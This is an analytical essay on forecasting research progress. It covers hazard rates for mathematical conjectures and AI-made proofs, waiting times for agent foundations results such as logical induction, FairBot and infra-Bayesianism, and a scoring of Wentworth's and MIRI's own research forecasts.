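A forecaster who estimates the rate from past cases will adjust too slowly if the rate jumps. Hisano and Sornette's fit rested on 42 settled conjectures, which at 1% a year corresponds to about 4,200 problem-years of waiting. If 8 of their 80 open conjectures were settled in one year, a rate of 10%, the estimate would rise only to 50/4,280, or 1.17%. If that higher rate continued until all 80 were settled, they would add about 800 problem-years, and the estimate would still be only 122/5,000, or 2.4%. The estimate stays too low because the long earlier record outweighs the new data. Using only recent years would fix this but leave almost no data, since six Millennium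 problems at 1% a year produce one solution every 17 years on average.

Gott's rule and Laplace's rule fail differently because they use only a problem's age, so solving one problem doesn't change the forecast for another. Laplace's rule gives P versus NP a 1.8% chance of being solved in the coming year whether or not someone has just proved the Riemann hypothesis. Both rules also treat a long wait as evidence of difficulty, so they gave the Riemann hypothesis the lowest chance of any problem in the table of AI results. In Sempere's five-year count, a surge in solutions could even make Laplace's rule look better than it is, because it predicted more solutions than the constant rates did.

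Extending the pace of 2026 into the future would be just as risky. In Adamczewski's experiment, one cheap sweep settled 30% of the conjectures, but a second sweep with the same model and budget would presumably settle far fewer, because the first had already settled the easiest. If AI systems stopped improving, the hazard rate would spike and then fall as they ran out of problems they could settle. It stays high only while better systems or larger budgets keep making more problems solvable.

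In Adamczewski's data, the share of conjectures solved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, or three points per doubling. This matches Cotton-Barratt's simpler model, in which every doubling of effort is equally likely to bring success. If the trend in the data continued from 44% at $200, the share would reach 100% at about $80 million. Better models raised the share solved on the same conjectures from 9% to 30% in about three months, at a similar cost per solution. On that trend, achieving the same gain through spending alone would take more than a hundredfold increase.

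### Whether any method could have given warning

Forecasting methods based on effort instead of years were the best suited to AI proofs. If the total work done on a problem doubles, Cotton-Barratt's model gives a 50% chance of a solution during the doubling when α = 1, and 29% when α = 0.5, however little time the doubling takes. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. If an agent's hour is equivalent to a mathematician's hour, that is 440 working years in less than four days.

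Nobody knows whether an agent's hour is worth that much, a tenth as much, or ten times as much. This value would have been even harder to guess in 2024. Someone forecasting from effort then could have said that a jump would follow if AI systems became competent researchers in large numbers, which is roughly what Krusinga said in 2018, but would have needed a separate forecast of AI progress to give a date.

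Detecting the jump after it had begun was much more feasible. In a fixed list of 100 conjectures with a hazard rate of 1% a year, about one should be solved each year, and four or more would be solved in only 2% of years. If the true rate rises to 11%, the fourth solution should arrive in four or five months. The same test on the six Millennium problems would have given no signal until the last three months of the record, so a long list of modest problems is far better for detecting a jump than a short list of famous ones. But the forecaster needs to know the normal rate for modest problems, which nobody had measured well.

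Bloom's index was the obvious list to watch, but its totals are hard to interpret. Before AI played much part, about five or six problems a month changed from open to solved. Scientific American reported that AI tools helped move about 100 problems to solved between October 2025 and February 2026, or more than 20 a month, mostly by finding old proofs in the literature. Bloom also kept adding problems. The index had 685 open problems out of 1,105 at the end of October 2025 and 652 out of 1,217 the following August. Between 33 and 145 problems changed status in that time, depending on how many of the 112 additions were already solved when he listed them. That is roughly 4 to 15 a month, a range that includes the rate before AI.

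Tests on fixed sets of problems gave clearer evidence. By the end of May 2026, forecasters could have known that AI had solved 9 of 353 Erdős statements on its own and had disproved a famous conjecture from 1946. That was enough evidence to stop assuming a constant rate, six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but not enough to predict which major problem would be solved next. The Decoder's August assessment of the Millennium problems was out of date within weeks, even though it came after the unit distance result, the Jacobian counterexample and OpenAI's ten advances.

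## How fast results in decision theory and logical uncertainty have come

The Riemann hypothesis has had the same exact statement for 167 years, so its waiting time is easy to calculate. Most of the central problems of agent foundations began without an exact statement. To calculate the waiting time for one of these, a forecaster has to decide when someone first described the problem clearly enough for others to work on it, and which later result counts as an answer. Either decision can change the waiting time by decades.

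### Logical uncertainty before 2016

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the problem of logical uncertainty back to at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good discussed it. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the laws of probability so that a reasoner has to respect a logical implication only after discovering it. His proposal didn't specify what probability to give a statement in the meantime. In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman suggested requiring consistency only within the limited set of sentences that a reasoner is considering.

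More technical proposals came after 2010. In 2012 Abram Demski described a computable procedure whose probabilities become fully consistent if it runs forever. In the same year, Marcus Hutter and colleagues listed requirements in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* and proved that some assignments of probability meet them all. No computation can approximate such an assignment, as Sawin and Demski showed.

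It is hard to give mathematical statements sensible probabilities before they are proved. Getting provable statements right in the long run is easy, because a program could give every statement probability 0 and change it to 1 when it found a proof.

### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives a statement probability 0.3 must buy or sell shares in it at 30 cents. The reasoner posts new prices every day, while a separate process slowly lists proved theorems. Traders are programs that place orders based on the prices so far.

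The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the reasoner. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. It exploits the reasoner if there is a limit to what it can lose but no limit to what it can gain. To value a trader's shares on a given day, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling statements true or false that simple logic and the theorems listed so far do not rule out.

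Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the theorem appears on the list on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $50 by then, which is the most it can ever have at risk. Its 100 shares are now worth $100, and each later purchase adds another 50 cents of profit. Its gains have no limit, so the reasoner fails the criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that some reasoner passes by merging all the efficient traders into one. They gave each trader a budget and a weight that shrinks with its place in the list, to limit the combined trader's losses. On day *n*, their algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. Its total gain is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. If any trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, so none can.

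Suitable prices always exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. The sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" shows why this rule is needed. The sentence is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling, there would be no stable price, but a trader that switches gradually will neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

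Many other properties follow from the criterion. The prices must settle down, since a trader could profit from endless swings by buying low and selling high. In the limit, they obey the laws of probability. A reasoner that meets the criterion, called a logical inductor, also learns to predict theorems ahead of their proofs. For example, a program might quickly write down a series of true statements whose proofs take 1 day for the first, 10 days for the second, 100 for the third, and so on. A logical inductor eventually gives the *n*th statement a probability close to 1 by day *n*. If no efficient method can predict the digits of pi, it gives a distant digit about a 10% chance of being a 7.

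### What logical induction left open

Garrabrant and colleagues call their work "a partial solution". They list 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and their algorithm has 12 of them. They built it to satisfy only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and showed that the other ten follow. The algorithm lacks three of the remaining five properties, and it is unclear whether it has the other two. One of the missing three, complete confidence in a general law after seeing all its instances, is impossible to combine with the rest.

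The other two missing properties matter more for building an agent. One is efficiency. The algorithm finds its prices by brute-force search against a growing set of traders, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal". They also prove that no logical inductor can have a computable deadline for becoming confident in provable statements. Such a deadline would make it possible to decide whether any given statement is provable, which no algorithm can do in general. One could search for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time, and one search would always succeed because the price of an unprovable statement stays below some level short of $1.

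The last missing property is the ability to focus computation on the facts that matter for a decision. For example, a user who cares about Goldbach's conjecture cannot direct the algorithm to work on it.

Logical induction, the best-known result on logical uncertainty, also left open the problem of logical counterfactuals from the 2014 agenda, which decision theory needed solved. This problem falls under one of the two unclear properties. If the program of an agent that uses a logical inductor will choose one action, the choice of any other contradicts a logical fact. In the limit, the inductor gives that other choice probability 0, and nobody has proved that its probabilities conditional on such an event are reasonable.

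Ten years after *Logical Induction*, some specialists still treat the main question as open. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no computable assignment of probabilities to arithmetical statements can give every theorem probability 1 and obey the usual addition rule. The best possible assignments are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value, but without indicating how close each guess is. They conclude that they do not know how to define a computable probability that learns logically, and they do not cite *Logical Induction*.

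Their theorem does not contradict the 2016 result. A logical inductor's daily prices are computable but not fully consistent, while their limiting values are consistent but only limit-computable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore reached the lowest level of complexity that Mercier and colleagues show to be possible, and also proved something about the daily prices. One remedy Mercier and colleagues suggest is to require only that someone who has learned *A*, and that *A* implies *B*, concludes *B*, which is close to what Hacking proposed in 1967.

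### Newcomb's problem after 1969

Philosophers had exact rival theories for Newcomb's problem within nine years of Nozick's 1969 paper on it. Richard Jeffrey had already published the standard version of evidential decision theory in 1965, and Gibbard and Harper's causal formulas followed in 1978. The two camps then spent decades on test cases. In the best known, a brain lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smoking is a sign of cancer but does no harm itself. Causal theorists say that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, and they accuse evidential theorists of avoiding bad news instead of bad outcomes.

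Causal and evidential decision theory both choose the act that is best given what the agent now knows. Later theories rejected this step, including updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the website LessWrong in 2009. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. If the coin lands tails, causal and evidential agents keep the $100, since paying now gains them nothing. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

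Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares followed in 2017 with functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Under the theory, an agent should choose the output that leads to the best results, given that the function returns the same output wherever it is computed. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor also computed the function when it modelled the agent, so the agent should take one box. To apply the theory, the agent has to work out what would be true if the function had a different output, and no one has a general method for that. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals, which *Logical Induction* also left unsolved.

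*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) continued the debate by linking the smoking case to Newcomb's problem through a chain of small changes. The lesion affects the desire to smoke in the first case and people's decision rule in the second. The third case is a Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, and the fourth is the standard version. Nearly everyone accepts the causal answer in the first case, so anyone who takes one box in the fourth has to say where the reasoning changes. According to the paper, functional decision theory should recommend smoking in the second case too, because other people's decisions make no difference to the smoker. It adds that if one-boxers' wealth counts against causal theory, it counts equally against functional theory in the paper's concrete version of the problem.

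*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes that the exact wording of Newcomb's problem varies from author to author. It calls Nozick's original verbose and gives a shorter version intended to capture the essence.

### Two surveys eleven years apart

Professional philosophers answered a question about Newcomb's problem in the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys. Their answers provide a more objective test of whether the argument is ending.

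| | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | 31% | 39% |
| Take one box | 21% | 31% |
| Other answers, including undecided | 47% | 30% |
| Two-boxers' share of those who chose | 60% | 56% |

The last row moved four points towards an even split. If opinion were converging on an answer, the figure would move steadily towards 0% or 100%. The change could easily be chance, because about 490 philosophers chose a side in 2009, which gives that year's figure alone a standard error of roughly two points. The surveys also drew on different groups and treated skipped questions differently, which may explain most of the fall in other answers.

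Specialists were no closer to accepting functional decision theory's recommendation to take one box. Of the 31 decision theorists in the 2009 survey, 61% would take both boxes and 26% would take one. Someone who predicted in 1969 that exact theories would arrive by 1980 would have been right, but a prediction that two-thirds of the philosophers who take a side would agree would still not have come true after half a century.

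### Programs that read each other's code

The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player in a game submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a program can then safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls this program CliqueBot and points out that it fails to cooperate with an equivalent program whose code is formatted differently.

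Mihály Bárász and colleagues removed this limitation in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Their FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other.

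By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", they also prove *S*. Let *S* be "both FairBots cooperate". If *S* has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes *S* true. The axioms can prove this about the two programs, so by Löb's theorem they prove *S*, and both FairBots cooperate. If the axioms prove only truths about what programs do, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it.

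FairBot may have to search proofs of unlimited length, so it is not yet a usable program. Andrew Critch gave a version with a limit in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Two copies of this version, which searches only proofs of up to *k* symbols, cooperate if *k* is large enough. In 2026, Levine still lists the size of *k* needed in a specific proof system as an open problem, and suggests starting with a table of the smallest *k* that works for actual pairs of programs.

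Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalized the theory in Lean, with software that writes the cooperation proofs for given pairs of programs. Other researchers avoid proofs by having each program run its opponent's code and respond to the result. Each program sometimes acts without running the other's code, so that the two don't simulate each other forever.

The wait was ten years, from 2004 to 2014, if we count from Tennenholtz. But *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites related work by Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. If we count from McAfee, the wait was 30 years.

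### The Löbian obstacle to self-trust

The theorem that lets FairBots cooperate also makes it hard for an agent to trust itself, an obstacle Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. An agent that acts only when it has proved the action safe might want to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't check every future action in advance, so it would like to rely on the general principle that any action the successor proves safe is safe.

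Löb's theorem applies to the principle that if an agent's axioms prove an action is safe, then it is safe. If the axioms proved this principle for every action, they would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. An agent with sound axioms therefore cannot accept the principle in full. It can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but that successor would need to give its own successor even weaker axioms, and so on.

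*Logical Induction* got around part of the obstacle three years later by replacing proof with probability. A logical inductor comes to expect its future probabilities to be more accurate than its present ones, without running into the usual paradoxes. Garrabrant and colleagues say the exact kind of self-trust it achieves is subtle enough to need its own paper. The result also falls short of what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, because a logical inductor has beliefs but takes no actions, so it never has to decide whether to build a successor.

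### Players who model each other

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who learn by Bayes' rule in a repeated game end up close to an equilibrium, as long as each starts out giving some probability to what the others actually do. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and it is surprisingly hard to meet. If both players consider only strategies in a certain set, the best reply to that range of possibilities may lie outside the set, and then each player will use a strategy that the other has ruled out. Enlarging the set may not help, because the best replies to the larger set may lie outside it as well.

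*Reflective Oracles* (2015) offered a solution. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if that program can consult the oracle too. A program could try to contradict the oracle by asking whether it is itself more likely than not to output 1, and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly the one in the question. In this case it says yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, which matches the probability in the question.

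The next year, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to build a set of strategies that contains the best replies to itself, which answered the formal question 23 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extended the idea, but says the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. There are many reflective oracles, some limit-computable and some not, and it is unclear why independent players would choose the same one.

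### Worlds too large to model

Infra-Bayesianism is the newest of the six cases. Theories of learning usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is the true description of the world. An agent inside its world can hardly satisfy this assumption, a problem the 2014 agenda listed under realistic world-models. In August 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish an alternative in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and the agent picks the policy with the best worst case. If the agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, it will pay up to 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and the same for one that pays $1 on tails.

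The method also favors taking one box in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Kosoy and Appel count any case in which the predictor is wrong as infinitely good for the agent, so such a case is never the worst one. The worst case is then $1,000,000 for an agent that takes one box and $1,000 for an agent that takes both.

Performance guarantees took several more years. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) covers a learner that chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. It gives upper and lower bounds on regret, which is how far the learner falls short of what it could have secured if it had known the right hypothesis. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers a wider range of problems. In one of its models, the agent believes only that a recommended action will bring at least a certain amount of reward and future value, and has no beliefs about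 the alternatives.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) moves from theorems to working agents. It also argues that causal and evidential decision theory both misdescribe the causal structure of Newcomb's problem, adding another position to a debate that the surveys show is far from over.

### The waiting times

For each problem, the next table uses the starting date most often given and the first general, exact theory or theorem.

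| Problem | Stated | First major result | Wait | Still open in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for unproved statements | 1967 | Logical induction, 2016 | 49 years | An efficient method, and its use in decisions |
| Newcomb's problem | 1969 | Causal decision theory, 1978 | 9 years | Which choice is rational |
| Grain of truth | 1993 | Reflective-oracle solution, 2016 | 23 years | Why players would share an oracle |
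| Cooperation between programs | 2004 | FairBot, 2014 | 10 years | How long a proof search it takes |
| Löbian obstacle | 2013 | Logical induction, 2016 | 3 years | When to trust a successor's actions |
| Worlds too large to model | 2014 | Infra-Bayesianism, 2020 | 6 years | How far the guarantees extend |

The median wait is 9.5 years, compared with half-lives of 53 to 117 years for famous conjectures, but most of these results are partial. Only two answer a formal question as it was posed: whether programs can cooperate safely without being identical, and whether a large set of strategies can contain its own best replies. If only those two count, the other four problems are still open after 12 to 59 years, and the estimate has to include those years too.

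| What counts as an answer | Answers | Problem-years of waiting | Yearly rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any major result | 6 | 100 | 6% | 12 years |
| A formal question answered as posed | 2 | 174 | 1.1% | 60 years |
| An answer that leaves no important part open | 0 | 196 | No estimate | No estimate |

The choice of standard changes the rate by a factor of five. Hacking and Tennenholtz each offered a partial answer in the same work that set out the problem, so a looser standard that counted partial answers would make both waits zero. That would raise the rate to about 15% a year and shorten the half-life to less than five years. Using earlier starting dates, Good in 1950 for logical uncertainty and McAfee in 1984 for program equilibrium, lowers the 6% rate to 4.4%.

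The 60-year half-life is close to the 69 years that Hisano and Sornette's rate implies for mathematical conjectures, but two answers are too few to show that the rates match. If the rate is constant, two answers in 174 problem-years are compatible with rates from about 0.14% to 4.2% a year, or half-lives from 500 years down to 17. The range for the six major results is still wide, at 2% to 13% a year.

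The sample is also hand-picked in a way that favours short waits. Each problem is in the table because work on it produced something. Problems that attracted a few papers and no theorem are hard to find, and nobody keeps a list of them as Bloom does for Erdős's questions. If three more topics from the 2014 agenda belonged in the table and had produced nothing comparable in 12 years, the rate for major results would drop from 6% to 4.4%, and the rate for formal questions from 1.1% to just under 1%.

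The six cases are also not independent. Logical induction appears twice. Four of the results date from 2014 to 2016, and all four came wholly or partly from people working with MIRI, several of whom wrote more than one of the papers. Philosophers had known about logical uncertainty for decades before this group started working on it, and the main result came within about four years of Demski's 2012 procedure. If the wait for that result is measured from 2012, it changes from the longest in the table to one of the shortest.

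## What researchers in agent foundations predicted about their own work

Few agent foundations researchers have put dates on their own future results. The fullest public record comes from John Wentworth, who posted a research plan in December 2021 and an update on its progress every December from 2022 to 2025.

### Wentworth's plan

*The Plan* (Wentworth, 2021) aims for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The first step is to clear up basic confusions about agency, such as whether a bacterium has a model of its world and how to tell that one agent is trying to help another. The second is to build an AI that learns human values correctly. Wentworth gave the plan a better than even chance of working before someone builds AGI, and his median guess was that AGI was 10 to 15 years away.

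These odds compare two uncertain dates. If both events have a constant hazard rate, the chance that the plan succeeds first is

(median wait for AGI) / (median wait for AGI + median wait for the plan).

If the median wait for AGI is 12.5 years, even odds that the plan finishes first mean that its median wait is also 12.5 years. A plan with a median wait of 8 years would have a 61% chance of finishing first. Nobody can score such a forecast until the plan is finished or AGI arrives.

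Wentworth also made two forecasts with nearer dates. He expected that in about five years, people in alignment would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having "a general roadmap and toolset". He based the figure on a rough look at the rate of progress and a gut feeling. At the very least, he expected to have a workable approach of his own by then, whether or not anyone else adopted it. He also said he expected or hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

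Wentworth expected to go much faster than MIRI had because he thought MIRI had been asking slightly the wrong questions. It had studied how to design an AI with provable guarantees, but he argued that nobody who wanted to understand a bacterium's decisions would start from proofs. He thought a theory of agents in general would be easier to find, because biology, economics and machine learning provide plenty of data to test it on.

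This argument may be sound, but he set aside the closest reference class he had, the six problems in the last section. Those problems yielded major results at a rate of about 6% per problem per year. At that rate, a given problem has a 17% chance of a major result within three years and a 27% chance within five.

### One year in

In his first update, also headed *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth wrote that he had privately estimated eight years for the whole plan. He allowed about three years for the core concepts of agent foundations and five for making the theory work in practice, with some overlap. He published more cautious odds to allow for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. After one year, his gut feeling was that progress was on or slightly ahead of the eight-year schedule, so he had seven years left.

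The deadline for the algorithms had passed by then, and he reported that he did not have them. He and a colleague had tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but the attempt "basically did not work". A narrower experiment on a neural network that generates images went well. He had also spent much of the year attending conferences and training other researchers. He said that, overall, theory had moved faster than he expected and practice a little slower, and that this could be a sign of theory losing touch with reality.

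The 2022 update also contains the only forecast in these posts with both a probability and a deadline. Wentworth gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. His evidence was that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all arrived at roughly the same theoretical problem by early 2022. Interpretability researchers seemed to be approaching it through experiments.

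### Natural latents

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell had a mathematical result about natural abstraction, the idea that many different kinds of mind, trained in the same environment, end up using the same concepts. *The Plan* (2023) illustrates the idea with molecules bouncing in a container. The collisions magnify any small uncertainty about where the molecules started, until almost nothing an observer knew at the start helps predict their motion. The total energy remains useful because the collisions conserve it. So a human and a superintelligence would both have to summarise the gas by its energy, volume and number of molecules.

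A natural latent is a summary of a system that meets two conditions. The parts of the system must be independent given the summary, and an observer must be able to work out the summary from any one part. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 20,000 times, in two batches of 10,000. An observer can work out the bias almost exactly from either batch, and an observer who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent of the two batches.

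If two minds use summaries that each meet both conditions, the minds agree in the sense that either summary can be calculated from the other. One mind's summary, *M*, makes the two parts independent, so given *M*, anything calculated from the first part is independent of anything calculated from the second. The other mind's summary, *R*, can be calculated from each part alone, so given *M*, *R* is independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so *M* determines *R*. Because both summaries meet both conditions, the same argument shows that *R* determines *M*.

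Wentworth's earlier models of abstraction needed infinite systems and a particular kind of diagram of how variables depend on each other. Natural latents work in finite systems and with any probabilistic model, even when their conditions hold only approximately.

This is a major result by the looser standards of the last section, and it came about two years after the plan, but Wentworth had not forecast it. In 2021 he expected working algorithms, followed by theorems on why evolved and trained systems divide into semi-independent modules. In 2023 he hoped for a "grand theorem" that certain structures inside a trained system would tend to match the natural abstractions in its surroundings, but he gave no date for it.

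### The dates that came due

At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that he had largely given up hope of the field soon agreeing on its questions and methods. Much of his optimism had come from that hope, and he now put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell had spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on natural latents, which they considered a major mistake because it didn't work well and taught them little. They estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. Even so, he thought two people had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020.

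In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth suggests that natural latents may be the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and calls the search for the next one "wide open". The theory identifies the information a good summary must contain, but gives little guidance on what form the summary should take or how the summarised quantities affect each other. For example, it can identify a gas's energy and volume without supplying the gas laws. Wentworth understands even less about how a neural network represents the patterns it has learned.

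| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions | 2021 | Mid-2022 | Missed |
| Core concepts of agent foundations | 2021, revealed in 2022 | End of 2024 | Missed, with one important piece in place |
| 40% chance that the field converges on decoding neural networks | 2022 | End of 2024 | Apparently did not happen |
| The field has a shared roadmap and tools | 2021 | About the end of 2026 | Wentworth had largely given up hope by 2024 |
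| The whole plan | 2021, revealed in 2022 | End of 2029 | Not yet due |
| Better than even odds of success before AGI | 2021 | No fixed date | Lowered to below 50% in 2024 |

If the field did not converge, the 40% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16. But many more people were studying the insides of neural networks by 2024, and a generous judge might count that as convergence, which would make the score 0.36. Wentworth hadn't said how an outsider could tell what the field was "primarily" working on.

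The private estimate is also hard to judge, because he expected theory and practice to overlap and never listed the core concepts. Missing the three-year mark doesn't rule out finishing by the end of 2029, but he would have to complete the theory and make it work in practice in the time he had set aside for practice alone.

### How close his critics thought he was

One reader of the 2025 update told Wentworth that his progress did not match his stated beliefs about how close he was. The reader thought Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, an error Francis Bacon criticised in Aristotle's followers. As a result, the reader argued, the theory was too simple and lumped together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the concept of a tree. The reader recommended studying many individual words and concepts in detail before generalising.

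A second reader went further, estimating that at least 10,000 people in history had done as much as Wentworth and Lorell to explain how concepts work. This reader compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. The first critic disagreed with that comparison and ranked Wentworth's philosophical work on alignment third, behind that of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter. The second reader thought Wentworth was very likely in the top ten for understanding of alignment. Both doubted his schedule despite their high opinion of him.

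Wentworth had answered a related criticism a year earlier from another reader, who worried that most of the difficulty would lie in getting results on real neural networks, so more theorems about other systems would not be much progress. Wentworth replied that putting the theory into practice had been about as hard as he expected. He worried more about the opposite mistake of learning facts about current networks that would not apply to future ones.

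If he is right, experiments on current networks are a poor measure of how far the theory has progressed, and it is unclear what a forecaster should measure instead. Outsiders also see only part of the work. Wentworth had many ideas he had never properly written down, according to someone who started working with him in January 2026.

### MIRI's programme of 2017

In early 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort from agent foundations to new research directions that involved more engineering and were mostly kept private. One aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" (MIRI 2020). Soares, then its executive director, wanted a way to build AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network through many small adjustments.

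MIRI (2019) published one researcher's December assessment of his work. Progress had been slower than expected but "steady", in that he felt less confused each week than the week before. For example, several problems that looked unrelated would turn out to need the same mathematical tool. He had expected exciting results sooner, and now expected them "reasonably soon".

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. They gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly for how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

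MIRI forecast its staff and spending much more precisely than its research. At the end of 2017 it aimed to hire about ten researchers in two years, and it hired eight, with a ninth due to start two months later. In 2018 it estimated that it would spend $4.4 million to $5.5 million in 2019, and it spent about $6 million. Its estimate for 2020 was $6.4 million to $7.4 million, and by December it expected to spend slightly more than that. Readers can check these forecasts against the outcomes, but they can't check "reasonably soon" in the same way.

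Soares in 2019 and Wentworth in 2022 both judged their progress largely by feel, and both lost much of their hope within about two years. A researcher who becomes less confused may be making real progress, but can't tell from that how much confusion is left. A mathematician with a well-posed problem can at least compare the best partial result with the statement to be proved.

### The older agent foundations work

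MIRI's original agent foundations research, which Soares's verdict did not cover, continued on a smaller scale. In 2020 MIRI named two lines of this research as its most interesting public work. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without fixing the boundary between agent and environment in advance. The other was infra-Bayesianism, which led to performance guarantees in 2024 and 2025. Abram Demski also published a revised argument that a causal decision theorist can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss, which he called "a large-ish decision theory result".

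MIRI's leaders were more excited about their 2017 programme, which largely failed, than about a line of work that produced theorems. This suggests that they were poor judges of where results would come first, as Hilbert reportedly was. But the comparison is incomplete, because most of the 2017 programme is unpublished and its goal was more practical.

During 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. MIRI (2024) announced in June that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave to continue its work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become "increasingly pessimistic" that this type of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

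Soares and Yudkowsky gave no date for their judgement, but forecasts of AGI suggest a rough one. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median expected wait for AGI was 9 years. The mean was 14.6 years, raised partly by one answer of 52 years. If the deadline is nine years, the rates in the last section give a 43% chance of a major result on any one problem, but only a 9% chance of answering a formal question as posed. Pessimism is reasonable if "significant" means answering a formal question as posed, but much less so if it means a major result. They may also have meant something harder than either, such as a theory good enough to make a superintelligent AI safe.

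Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he would mostly continue working on agent foundations. His main question was when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its desirable properties. This question continues the work on self-trust that began with the Löbian obstacle. He gave no date for an answer. He thought secrecy had slowed MIRI's research considerably by depriving it of outside feedback, although some of his colleagues disagreed. Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy also appear not to have published dated forecasts of their own results.

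### A hundred years or three hundred

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to an estimate in years in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than any human. Their answer depends on whether people can learn from failure. They think humanity would probably solve the problem without much trouble if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But if people had three hundred years to develop a theory and no chance to try it on a superintelligent AI, they would very likely settle on a wrong answer.

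They reason that scientists often agree on a false theory until evidence forces them to drop it. Here the evidence would be an AI that kills everyone, so nobody would be left to correct the theory. Neither estimate can be scored, because nobody will get a hundred years of retries.

A key question for forecasting is whether theorists can test their ideas. If they can't, they may spend more years proving theorems without getting any closer to a correct theory. Wentworth thinks they can test many of their ideas, because a theory of natural abstraction also has to fit gases, rigid objects and other ordinary physical systems. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that and still doubt that a theory that works for gases would also work for a superintelligence.

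### Fourteen people and a whiteboard

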